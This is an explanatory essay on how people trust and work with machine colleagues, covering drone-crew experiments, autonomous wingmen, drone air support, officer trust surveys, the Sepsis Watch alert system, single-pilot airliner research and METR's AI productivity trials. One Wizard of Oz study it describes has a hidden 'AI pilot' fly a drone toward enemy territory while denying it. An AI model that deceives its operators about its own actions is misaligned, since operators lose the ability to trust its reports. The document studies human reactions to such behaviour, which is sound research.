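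A later study gives some reason to doubt that they did. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, by Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, analysed what appear to be the same 30 crews as the training experiment described earlier. The researcher posing as the pilot answered questions but never volunteered information. Navigators still volunteered more to the pilot in missions with failures than in the first mission, which had none. (According to the paper's abstract, people volunteered less to the AI during failures, but the detailed results show otherwise.) Only the navigator knows where the drone should go, which is a strong reason to keep talking to a confused pilot, even one who says little in return. Navigators might have volunteered even more to a talkative pilot, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

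The expert's crews were the only ones whose scores improved across the missions. Their odds of coping with a surprise, such as a new target, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the software crews. The expert's good communication may explain much of this advantage, though some of it may have come from better flying.

### What if people only think the pilot is a machine?

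People might treat software differently because of what it does or because they believe it is software. An earlier experiment in the project isolated the effect of that belief. Twenty crews of three flew the drone, each with a human participant in another room as the pilot. The researchers told the navigator and photographer in half of the crews that the pilot was synthetic, and told those in the other half that the pilot was a person at another site.

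*Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) reported an early impression that people ignored the supposedly synthetic pilot and wrote to it tersely. In the final figures, however, crews that believed the pilot was synthetic exchanged an average of 109 messages per mission, compared with 102 in the other crews, which is not a significant difference. These counts give no sign that anyone was ignoring the pilot, though they cannot show whether the messages were terse.

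The label made no difference to performance either. Crews averaged 256 points with a "synthetic" pilot and 259 with a "remote" one. Crew members with the "synthetic" pilot made 36% more suggestions to each other, and Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that people want more control over a machine. But the effect varied between missions and was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

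The clearest result was that people rated the pilot more highly as a crew member, and were keener to work with it again, when they thought it was software. They may have expected little of a computer and been pleasantly surprised. Two details make this result less certain. The report prints "strongly agree" at both ends of the rating scale, presumably by mistake. Also, 90% of the people in the "synthetic" group said afterwards that they had at some point suspected the pilot was human, although the question itself may have suggested the idea.

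If the label does not change how well a crew performs, the software pilot's poor flying score was probably due to its own limitations. Researchers could have checked this by adding crews that worked with the real software but believed it was a person. The label does seem able to change people's opinion of a crew member even when its ability stays the same, which is a reason to be careful with ratings of any machine that people know is a machine.

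### What a hidden human can and cannot show

Building an agent that can fly a drone and discuss it takes years, so researchers often run a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the agent. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, ran one with 22 crews, who flew ten missions over two sessions a week or two apart. The hidden pilot used a restricted vocabulary like the real agent's. Sometimes a display failed or the pilot misunderstood a message. In the last ten minutes of the last mission, after a simulated cyberattack, the drone flew towards enemy territory while the pilot denied that it was doing so. Only 41% of the crews dealt with the attack successfully, although the navigators had been taught in training which place to avoid.

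The paper links low trust in the pilot to poor performance. It sorted 20 of the crews into three groups by their results and compared the groups' answers to 25 questions. On one question, the low-performing crews said they were less likely than the medium ones to tell the pilot about their own mistakes. The high-performing crews fell between the two. The published margins of error imply that only about four crews were low-performing. The crews answered the questions after flying, so poor results could just as easily have caused the low trust.

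Trust in the pilot also fell between the sessions, from 4.1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. (The paper gives the scale in opposite directions in two places. The direction used in the analysis is more plausible, because the other would mean that most participants were refusing to discuss their own errors.) Participants answered the second questionnaire soon after the pilot had flown towards the enemy and lied about it, so a crew that still trusted it as much as before would have been trusting it too much. McNeese and colleagues nevertheless treat the decline as a problem to solve with better agents or better training.

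A hidden human is good for studying how people react to a particular kind of behaviour. The researcher can make the pilot fail in the same way for every crew, including failures that would be rare in a real machine or that no one yet knows how to build. The method can't show whether software could behave as the script requires, or how often it would fail. Because the researcher chooses the failures, the experiment leaves out unplanned ones such as the software pilot's silence in four missions. The hidden human may also reveal more understanding than the script allows, for instance by pausing at a sensible moment.

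These studies can at least measure trust in a machine separately from trust in the crew around it. In an experiment in the video game Minecraft, 22 crews scouted terrain with two robotic vehicles while hidden researchers performed some of the vehicles' functions. The operators' average trust in their own vehicle fell from 6.4 on a seven-point scale at the start to 5.3 in the third of six phases, when one vehicle broke down. It had recovered by the fifth phase. Their trust in the crew as a whole hardly changed. An organisation that asks people only whether they trust their team could therefore miss a serious problem with a machine on that team.

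### Colleagues built on language models

Language models have much less difficulty with ordinary English than the software pilot had. In 2025 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. That year Harang Ju and Sinan Aral described an experiment in which more than 2,000 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could chat and edit the work. People with an agent produced more per worker and wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images.

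Both results suggest that a language model can take over part of a colleague's contribution to office work, but they are much weaker evidence about a drone crew. A person developing a product idea can take time over an answer and ask again, and loses little if the AI never speaks first. At a target, the photographer needs the right fact within seconds and may not know that it has changed. A fluent agent could pass every test of comprehension and still not give the photographer that fact in time.

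### What fighter pilots said about an autonomous wingman

Air Force researchers asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots about an autonomous wingman during interviews about ground-collision avoidance. The pilots read a description of an uncrewed aircraft that would fly itself but follow broad orders from the formation's lead pilot. They then said what would make it hardest to trust.

The pilots' leading concern was workload. A fighter pilot already has to fly, talk on the radio and fight, and leading a robot would add to that. They also worried about the robot's reliability and about having no human in it to make decisions. F-22 pilots in particular doubted that it could adapt to unfamiliar situations. Others mentioned hacking, who would be accountable for what the robot did, and the chance of it flying into them.

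When asked about an automatic system to prevent mid-air collisions, the same pilots mostly worried that it would interfere with their flying or fail to work. Auto-GCAS's designers had dealt with these concerns by giving that system one manoeuvre and a strict limit on when to use it. An autonomous wingman has many possible actions, so pilots want to know what it is trying to do as well as whether it works. The researchers recommended that pilots train with such an aircraft in unfamiliar situations and learn how it ranks its goals.

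The pilots also saw advantages in an autonomous wingman, which could attack the most dangerous targets, carry extra weapons and sensors, or jam enemy missile batteries without risking another pilot's life. Their answers focus on problems because the researchers had asked for the biggest barrier to trust. None of the pilots had flown with such an aircraft.

### The F-22 and its drone

The Air Force is now building these wingmen under the name Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It plans to have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all. The F-22 is due to be the first fighter to work with them, and its pilots have practised with an older drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, as a stand-in. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 over Nevada in a demonstration paid for by the companies involved, according to Breaking Defense (2025). FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration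 flight* reports that the pilot used a tablet. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes a later flight from Edwards Air Force Base in which the pilot had the drone fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of the new unmanned aircraft, the first such flight the Air Force has announced. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, built by Anduril. The aircraft's software worked out how to carry out the orders, and the aircraft performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Only one drone took part, according to ExecutiveGov.

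The flight demonstrated that an F-22 can pass orders to the drone in the air and that the drone's software can act on them, which is progress beyond simulator tests. But according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force has not disclosed which manoeuvres or tasks the drone performed, or any details of the software, so outsiders can't tell how hard the orders were to interpret. Even if everything went perfectly, one successful flight is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

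The announcement also does little to address the interviewed pilots' concerns. It includes no measurement of the F-22 pilot's workload, which could rise with a second or third drone. Broad orders should take less effort than steering, but only if the pilot does not feel obliged to check how the drone is carrying them out. The announcement does not mention a misunderstood order, a lost radio link or an enemy trying to confuse the software.

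Radio silence could bring back the software pilot's main weakness in a new form. The F-22 strictly limits its radio emissions to stay hard to detect, which, according to FlightGlobal, has made it difficult for the jet to communicate even with other crewed aircraft. A drone that reported everything its leader might want to know could help an enemy find them both. Its designers will have to decide which facts are worth the risk of transmitting. This is harder than the laboratory problem, where the software pilot could send an unlimited number of messages.

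The Air Force Test Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon. The drone may still supply much of the information behind that decision. The Patriot crews also had the authority to hold fire but little basis for using it, and a pilot who sees only what the drone reports will have just as little.

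### The argument over the word "teammate"

Many of these researchers call the machine a teammate. Bhatti and colleagues count a group as a team if it has two or more members with different roles who depend on one another for a common goal. The members may be people, machines or dogs. By that definition the software pilot was a teammate, since no one else could fly the drone and the software could not find the targets alone. McNeese and colleagues go further and describe autonomous agents and people as peers rather than as supervisor and subordinate.

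The word "teammate" is useful to designers because it leads them to ask what the photographer needs to hear from the machine and when. If they think of the machine as a tool, they are likely to ask whether it does its own task well, and the software pilot scored 889 on that measure. The researchers found the most interesting differences among the three crew types because they had measured what happened between crew members as well as the flying.

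The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is among the critics who think that comparing machines to colleagues misleads designers. He argues that computers are not like people, cannot take responsibility as people do, and are most useful when they do things no human colleague could. Designers who try to imitate a colleague may neglect these strengths. The software pilot is an elaborate example of such imitation. Its engineers gave it a simulated human mind, but its colleagues still had to write to it from templates.

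The critics also worry that people will trust a machine teammate for the wrong reasons. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Nass, Fogg and Moon in which people who depended on a computer for a shared result found it friendlier and thought its information was better. They acknowledge that this extra trust may not be well calibrated. Depending on a machine does not make its information more accurate. A human teammate who notices trouble will normally speak up, and an operator who expects the same of software may take its silence to mean all is well.

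The word "peer" also doesn't fit the military's plans well. The F-22 pilot gives the drone orders, which is closer to command than to partnership. In the Minecraft experiment, the researchers thought operators might have been supervising their vehicles more than working alongside them.

The label experiment does not settle the argument, because both groups were told that the pilot was a member of their team and differed only in what kind of pilot they were told it was. A direct test would give people the same imperfect machine, call it a "teammate" for some and a "tool" for others, and count how many of its errors each group caught. Until someone has done this with trained crews, the word "teammate" seems safer in a design office than in a cockpit. A plain list of what the drone will and won't report without being asked serves a pilot better.

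## How do colleagues, rank and blame affect what a crew accepts?

American soldiers under fire can ask for an air strike, which a specialist on the ground usually directs. In 2014 and early 2015, two political scientists surveyed about 450 people involved in this work, asking whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone overhead. Human pilots flew all armed drones remotely at that time, so respondents were also choosing between a pilot who shared some of the danger and one who did not.

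### Who should fly over troops under fire?

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, describe the survey of joint terminal attack controllers, who direct the strikes, and joint fires observers, who give them information about targets. The researchers visited bases, contacted veterans' groups and social media sites, and used a "snowball" sample, in which one respondent leads to the next.

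Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones in hypothetical missions with different risks. Almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and friendly fire was a serious danger, the two researchers reported in Foreign Affairs, and 63% preferred one when the mission was very risky for both the aircrew and the ground troops. In interviews, controllers also said they would rather have one crewed A-10, a jet built to attack ground targets, than ten flown remotely.

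One reason they gave was that they wanted a pilot with "skin in the game". Some pictured drone pilots as gamers drinking coffee, too far away to care about the troops.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A controller could think a drone capable and still ask for a crewed jet. Their "confidence" is close to what Lee and See call trust, and their "trust" is closer to an intention to rely on the machine.

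If unfamiliarity caused the preference, it should have been weaker among controllers who knew drones well. Macdonald and Schneider found no significant difference in preference between controllers who had directed an armed drone in combat and those who had not. Support for drones was about twice as high among controllers who had talked more than average with drone pilots, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Controllers who already liked drones may also have been more willing to talk to drone pilots.

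### What the drone crews replied

Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018) argued in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* that controllers' behaviour in combat contradicted the survey. The writers included senior pilots of the Predator and the Reaper, the main armed American drones. In the fighting for Sirte, Libya, over 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning that friendly troops were near enough to risk injury, and some hit within 25 metres of them. In Manbij, Syria, the two drones made about 40% of all coalition strikes.

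The drone pilots attributed this to the weapons. A fighter's smallest guided bomb could kill troops near the target, while a drone's Hellfire missile has a relatively small warhead. According to the pilots, controllers chose whichever aircraft suited the job, regardless of where the pilot was.

These figures show that controllers were willing to use drones at very close range, which is evidence against the claim that troops simply did not trust drones. They do not show whether controllers still preferred a pilot overhead. Testing that would require isolating the missions in which a drone and a crewed jet were both available and could both have done the job safely. Anderson and colleagues say controllers often had both available, but their totals do not separate those missions from the rest.

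Their criticism of the sample is stronger. Fires observers are not certified to direct strikes, so their answers may not reflect the views of the people who do. About half of the Marine Corps's controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft and might well favour those aircraft over drones. Snowball sampling tends to recruit friends who think alike. The survey also closed just as the campaign against Islamic State was giving many more controllers experience of drones.

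Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, objected that the fear of friendly fire from drones did not match the record. Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft in Iraq. They knew of one case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone had struck American troops, and dozens involving crewed aircraft. They admit that crewed aircraft were more numerous, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference. Anderson and colleagues report that drones made about 9% of strikes in the US Central Command region in 2016. If the risk per strike were equal, that share would produce about ten crewed incidents for every drone incident, so "dozens" to one still favors drones. But a single incident is very little to base a rate on, and the 9% comes from one year of a different campaign.

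The older distrust may have had good grounds. Anderson and colleagues' own figures show that since 2001 Predators had received less than 4% of the training time per flight hour that fighters got. They also concede that early drones had poor radios and carried few weapons. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) says that a drone pilot sees the battlefield as if through a straw, while a pilot in a cockpit can look around. A controller who asked for a crewed jet may have wanted that wider view as much as they wanted a pilot who shared the risk.

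Macdonald and Schneider left pilots out of the survey because pilots might favour their own aircraft. Several of their critics flew drones and could share that bias, which is a reason to check the critics' figures but not to dismiss them. The researchers say they were not trying to find out whether controllers' perceptions were accurate, so their results cannot show whether the preference for crewed aircraft was disuse or sound judgement.

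### What senior officers said they would trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 senior officers to find out which features of an AI system make officers trust it. The respondents were at the Army and Naval War Colleges and belonged to the group from which the military picks its generals and admirals. The survey is sometimes linked with West Point because Lushenko described it in an article for the academy's Modern War Institute.

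Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. A computer randomly varied nine features, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died, how many soldiers it saved, who regulated it and which other country had it. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so an analyst can estimate the effect of each one on the officers' ratings even though each officer sees only nine of the thousands of combinations.

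The officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, and Lushenko (2026) converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 in *AI, trust, and the war room*.

| Feature of the system described | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Human and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
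| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Civilian deaths affected officers' trust the most. Going from the lowest number of deaths to the highest lowered trust by 0.31, or about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point compared with shared control, and officers liked it least when the system carried out strikes. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or on whether China or Russia also had it.

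Officers in the survey knew the outcome, which no operator knows when deciding whether to rely on a machine. Someone who reads that a system killed many civilians and saved two soldiers can condemn it without judging how reliable it is. The ratings may therefore reflect whether officers approved of the results as much as whether they expected the machine to work.

It is also unclear how far the officers' answers apply to strategy. In his 2026 paper, Lushenko presents them as evidence on AI for strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using in a war, and the earlier article treats what are evidently the same answers as evidence about the battlefield. Lushenko argues that officers draw on similar considerations at both levels, which may be true, but the survey did not include separate questions about each.

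In a second survey, in November 2023, nearly 500 cadets training to become officers answered similar questions. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate ones, particularly when these contributed a great deal to the mission. Lushenko links this to their generation. But the cadets also had less experience, and none had yet been answerable for a unit's mistakes, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. If the difference in trust holds up, a junior officer might accept a machine that the commander would reject, and the higher-ranking officer would decide.

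Lushenko also notes that leaders set the norms in a unit, so subordinates may use a system, or say they trust it, because their superiors expect it. A commander who cites widespread use as proof that the troops trust the machine may be mistaking obedience for trust.

### How nurses got doctors to listen to an algorithm

Hospitals have ranks too. At Duke University's hospital, nurses had to pass warnings from an AI system called Sepsis Watch to doctors. A team at Duke built the system, which uses deep learning to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, a deadly complication of infection. Doctors can treat sepsis, but it is hard to recognise early, when treatment matters most. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins spent two years studying how the hospital fitted the tool into its work.

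The software reads patients' electronic records in the emergency department as staff update them. Duke's researchers had tuned it on 32 million data points from past patients. When it rates someone as high-risk, it sends an alert to an app. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, nurses from the hospital's rapid response team reviewed the app's output from 5 November 2018. These nurses normally go wherever a patient is deteriorating, and they were not emergency department staff. A nurse who thought an alert needed attention contacted the emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat the patient.

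This arrangement spared doctors from watching another screen, but it reversed the usual direction of advice. Nurses from another unit now told doctors which patients to worry about, based on a program that neither could inspect. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, struggled to answer when they asked why the software had picked out a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

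In Lee and See's terms, the doctors were asking about the tool's process, which the nurse couldn't describe. She could tell them how the tool had performed in the past, or what she had noticed in the patient's record herself. In the second case, they would be relying partly on her judgement.

Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call what the nurses did next "repair work". A new tool saves effort but also disrupts habits and lines of authority, and someone has to repair these before the tool is useful. Nurses worked around the emergency team's schedules, found tactful ways to pass on a risk score, and managed the irritation that an unwelcome call could cause. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue this labour, while the people who build the model get the credit for innovation. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an earlier paper on the same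 tool, reports that doctors advised against using the terms "AI" and "machine learning" with other doctors.

Leaving out the word "AI" can help a doctor judge an alert without hype or prejudice. But an experienced nurse's worry and a model's score go wrong in different ways, and a doctor who does not know which one prompted the call cannot allow for the difference.

The nurses may also have made the alerts that reached doctors more accurate. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts and 20 of the patients really have sepsis. A nurse reviews them all and holds back 40 of the 80 false alarms, along with one true case. The doctor then hears about 59 patients, of whom 19 have sepsis, so 32% of the calls are right instead of 20%. The doctor might well come to trust Sepsis Watch as a result, but that accuracy depends on the nurse as well as the software. If another hospital bought the software and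 sent its alerts straight to doctors, only 20% would be right, and there would probably be more complaints.

Duke kept using the tool, which is an achievement given that successful uses of machine learning in routine care are "exceedingly rare", according to Sendak, a physician who helped to lead the project. But continued use does not show that the tool saved lives. A tactful nurse can persuade a doctor to act on a false alarm as well as a true one, so someone has to follow what happened to the patients to know whether doctors were right to listen.

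### Who answers for a mistake?

A nurse who passes on a false alarm from software risks some of her standing with the doctor, and if she keeps quiet about a true one, the patient may die. Neither outcome affects the software. People who work with a machine have reason to ask who will be blamed when it goes wrong, and the answer can affect what they accept from it, regardless of how well it works.

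One officer in Lushenko's study demanded better than 95% accuracy from strike systems that left no human "to hold accountable". By that reasoning, having someone accountable partly makes up for lower accuracy. But someone who can be blamed, such as the tactical director an Army board wanted to reprimand after the F-18 shootdown, is a safeguard only if they can also catch the error.

Approval from above can instead protect the person who used the machine. Officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more, and Lushenko suggests that such approval may shield commanders from blame after an accident. The evidence for the link was weak (p < 0.10), and he did not ask the officers about blame. They might equally have thought that Congress would reject bad systems. Similarly, officers may have trusted regulated systems more because they believed those systems were safer, or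 only because they felt better protected from blame when using them.

Adding people to a decision also divides the responsibility for it. Askonas and Howard note that remote piloting lets more people check a strike, which they expect to reduce friendly fire. Yet in the one confirmed case of a drone striking American troops, at least four groups had approved the strike. Each may have assumed that another had checked more carefully. Extra checks help most when each person has different information and a clear duty to use it.

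### Can an airliner fly with one pilot awake?

In airlines, the debate about automation is also about whether a pilot should have a colleague in the cockpit. European rules require two pilots at the controls of any jet airliner, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two remain on duty. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps. A later step would be to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

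*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the manufacturers' case for letting one pilot fly alone during cruise. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that cruise is the quietest part of a flight. A pilot would fly alone only with the automatic flight controls engaged, no serious faults and no bad weather ahead. Better displays, help from the ground and equipment that detects when a pilot falls ill would make up for the missing colleague. Pilots are already allowed to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other pilot flies. Using fewer pilots on long flights would also save airlines money.

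The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch-led researchers to find out whether having one pilot fly while the other rests would be as safe as flying with two. They reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, ran a large survey and tested pilots in two full simulators. Each rest would last two to two and a half hours, and the resting pilot might have to deal with an emergency on waking.

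People think and react slowly for a while after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier studies suggest allowing up to 35 minutes for it to pass. The simulator trial found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews performed after an interrupted rest, but it had few participants and could easily have missed one. Crews did report finding it hard to come together as a team again, partly because one member had been out of touch with the flight for so long.

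Most pilots in the trials also had difficulty keeping to a fixed recovery period before the sleeper rejoined the work. They thought the wait was especially unrealistic if the captain had just woken. A captain is in command and answers for the aircraft, so would be unlikely to sit by while a junior colleague handled a failure alone. A safety case that assumed the captain would wait might therefore fail when the crew needed it.

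In a conclusion published in June 2025, EASA said that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise was as safe as two. It named five concerns: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as going to the toilet. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that both new technology and more research would have to come first.

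The finding is that evidence is missing, not that the idea is unsafe. Some of it was missing because the manufacturers gave no details of their planned systems. Rutten and colleagues write several times that they therefore could not judge how well those systems would support a crew. The companies may have wanted to protect trade secrets, or the systems may not have been far enough along to describe. Either way, regulators can't credit a machine with features they have not seen.

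Flying experience could not easily supply the missing evidence either. Suppose airliners with two pilots awake had one fatal accident in 5 million flights. By the rule of three, airlines would have to complete about 15 million flights with the smaller crew, without a fatal accident, to show with 95% confidence that its fatal accident rate was no higher. No regulator would allow that many flights before it was convinced. The case has to rest mostly on simulators, medical evidence and records of the new equipment in ordinary cockpits.

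### Safety arguments from people with jobs at stake

Pilot unions welcomed the finding. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, had argued that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety and that the plans would remove highly qualified safety professionals from the flight deck. In a statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the result "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to trade safety for commercial convenience.

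Pilots, manufacturers and airlines all have reasons to care about safety and reasons to exaggerate. Pilots would lose jobs under the plan, but they also know the work better than anyone else and would be on board if it went wrong. The manufacturers and airlines stand to gain money, though a crash would also do them serious harm. The simulator results are equally good evidence whichever side quotes them.

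People's interests affect which evidence they produce and how much they demand from the other side. EASA requires the new arrangement to be at least as safe as the present one. The European Cockpit Association says that new technology and rules must improve safety, not merely maintain it. A smaller crew that only matched today's safety record would fail that standard. The standard is defensible because air traffic is growing, and the same accident rate would mean more accidents. But if the improvement comes from the equipment, the unions can reply that airlines should install it and keep both pilots, and no simulator result could refute that argument. The remaining question is how much extra safety is worth the cost of a second pilot.

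The regulator's motives are open to dispute too. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says that EASA paused after strong opposition from unions, and that Airbus will probably continue its research. EASA gives only technical reasons. The opposition came before the decision, but that alone does not show that it caused the pause, and the unresolved problems in the researchers' report are enough to explain the pause on their own.

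EASA wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and to prove its benefits first in flights with two pilots. Testing with two pilots is sensible because a second person is there if the equipment fails. But much of the evidence will come from pilots who know that some of them could lose their jobs if the trials go well. They may be less willing to let a machine track their eyelids, or quicker to report its faults. Before the trials begin, EASA could agree with manufacturers and pilots on what counts as a fault and who will see the recordings.

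<!-- Editor: the "moral crumple zone" and the 2018 Tempe death are not written. No page supplied for this section covers either, and the researcher's note asks for sources first. They belong under "Who answers for a mistake?". -->

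## Can people tell whether an AI system is helping them?

European regulators want manufacturers to show that a smart cockpit reduces pilots' workload. Pilots' own reports may be unreliable evidence of this, because people can misjudge how much a machine has helped them. After a 2025 trial, software developers believed that AI tools had saved them about a fifth of their time, but the tools had slowed them down.

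To judge whether an AI tool saved time, a developer has to compare how long a job took with how long it would have taken without the tool. She has to guess the second time, because once she has fixed a bug with the tool, she can't fix the same bug for the first time without it. An experiment can do better by comparing many jobs done with the tool and many done without it.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

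METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because developers had already defined the tasks, they couldn't make AI look better by giving it easier work. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude models of the time. They completed 246 tasks, which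 took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before each task | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers expected a task that would take 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it. Afterwards they believed it had taken 80 minutes, but the measured time was 119.

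They misjudged how AI would change the time a task took, but otherwise estimated reasonably well. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long task from a short one.

Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the work seem quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

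One weakness of the trial is that the developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. But developers who believed AI was saving them time would probably have underreported their time on the AI tasks, which would have hidden a slowdown. The small number of developers is a bigger limitation. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the slowdown could have been slight, but even then the developers would have been wrong to think that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

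The setting also favoured the humans. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial at Google in which 96 engineers were given the same complex task. AI features cut the time by an estimated 21% or so, with a wide margin of error. A developer who already knows where the bug is likely to be has less to gain from an assistant than one seeing the code for the first time.

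### Why practice does not correct the mistake

Programming tasks vary so much in how long they take that a developer may not notice, even after a few months, that a tool is slowing her down. Suppose that about two-thirds of her tasks take between half and twice as long as she expects, and that AI cuts her time by 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, she would need to toss a coin before each of about 300 tasks to decide whether to use AI. At two hours a task, that is about 600 hours of work.

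Outside an experiment, developers don't normally do comparable tasks with and without AI. A developer who uses AI for everything has no recent tasks without it to compare, and one who uses it only for certain jobs is comparing different kinds of work. Her memory of AI solving a problem in five minutes may also easily outweigh a dozen small delays. The volunteers in the pasteurisation plant, by contrast, could watch the pump's output and got a score at the end of every run.

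### The second trial, and the developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). The slowdown in the first trial is therefore not a good guide to later tools. But both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the new figures unreliable.

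By then, many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

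A trial can greatly understate a tool's benefit if participants hold back the tasks it would speed up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by 5% on seven of them and 60% on the other three, saving 21.5% overall. If she submits only the seven, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

For this reason, METR thinks that its estimates are probably lower bounds and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026. In a short progress report, METR (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration" from more recent models, but its fuller account calls the same data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

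Even the direction of the error depends partly on developers' opinions. If developers held back the tasks that AI would have shortened most, the estimate is too low, as METR says. But the first trial found that such developers were poor judges of how much AI would help. Some may also have held back a task because working without AI had become unpleasant, whether or not it was slower. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

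Some developers had also begun to have an AI agent work on one task while they did something else. If three tasks each take two hours but overlap, a developer might finish them all in two and a half hours, so counting them as six hours of work would badly understate her speed.

METR is considering other designs, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same task would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would bring back the artificial conditions that the first trial was meant to avoid. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would prevent people from withholding tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR (2026) has also surveyed people about AI's effect on their work, though it regards surveys as flawed and has found that respondents struggle with complicated quantitative questions. The survey asks separately about speed and the value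 of their work, because someone can work faster on things that matter less.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main code. The company did not limit engineers' spending on AI tools.

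*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

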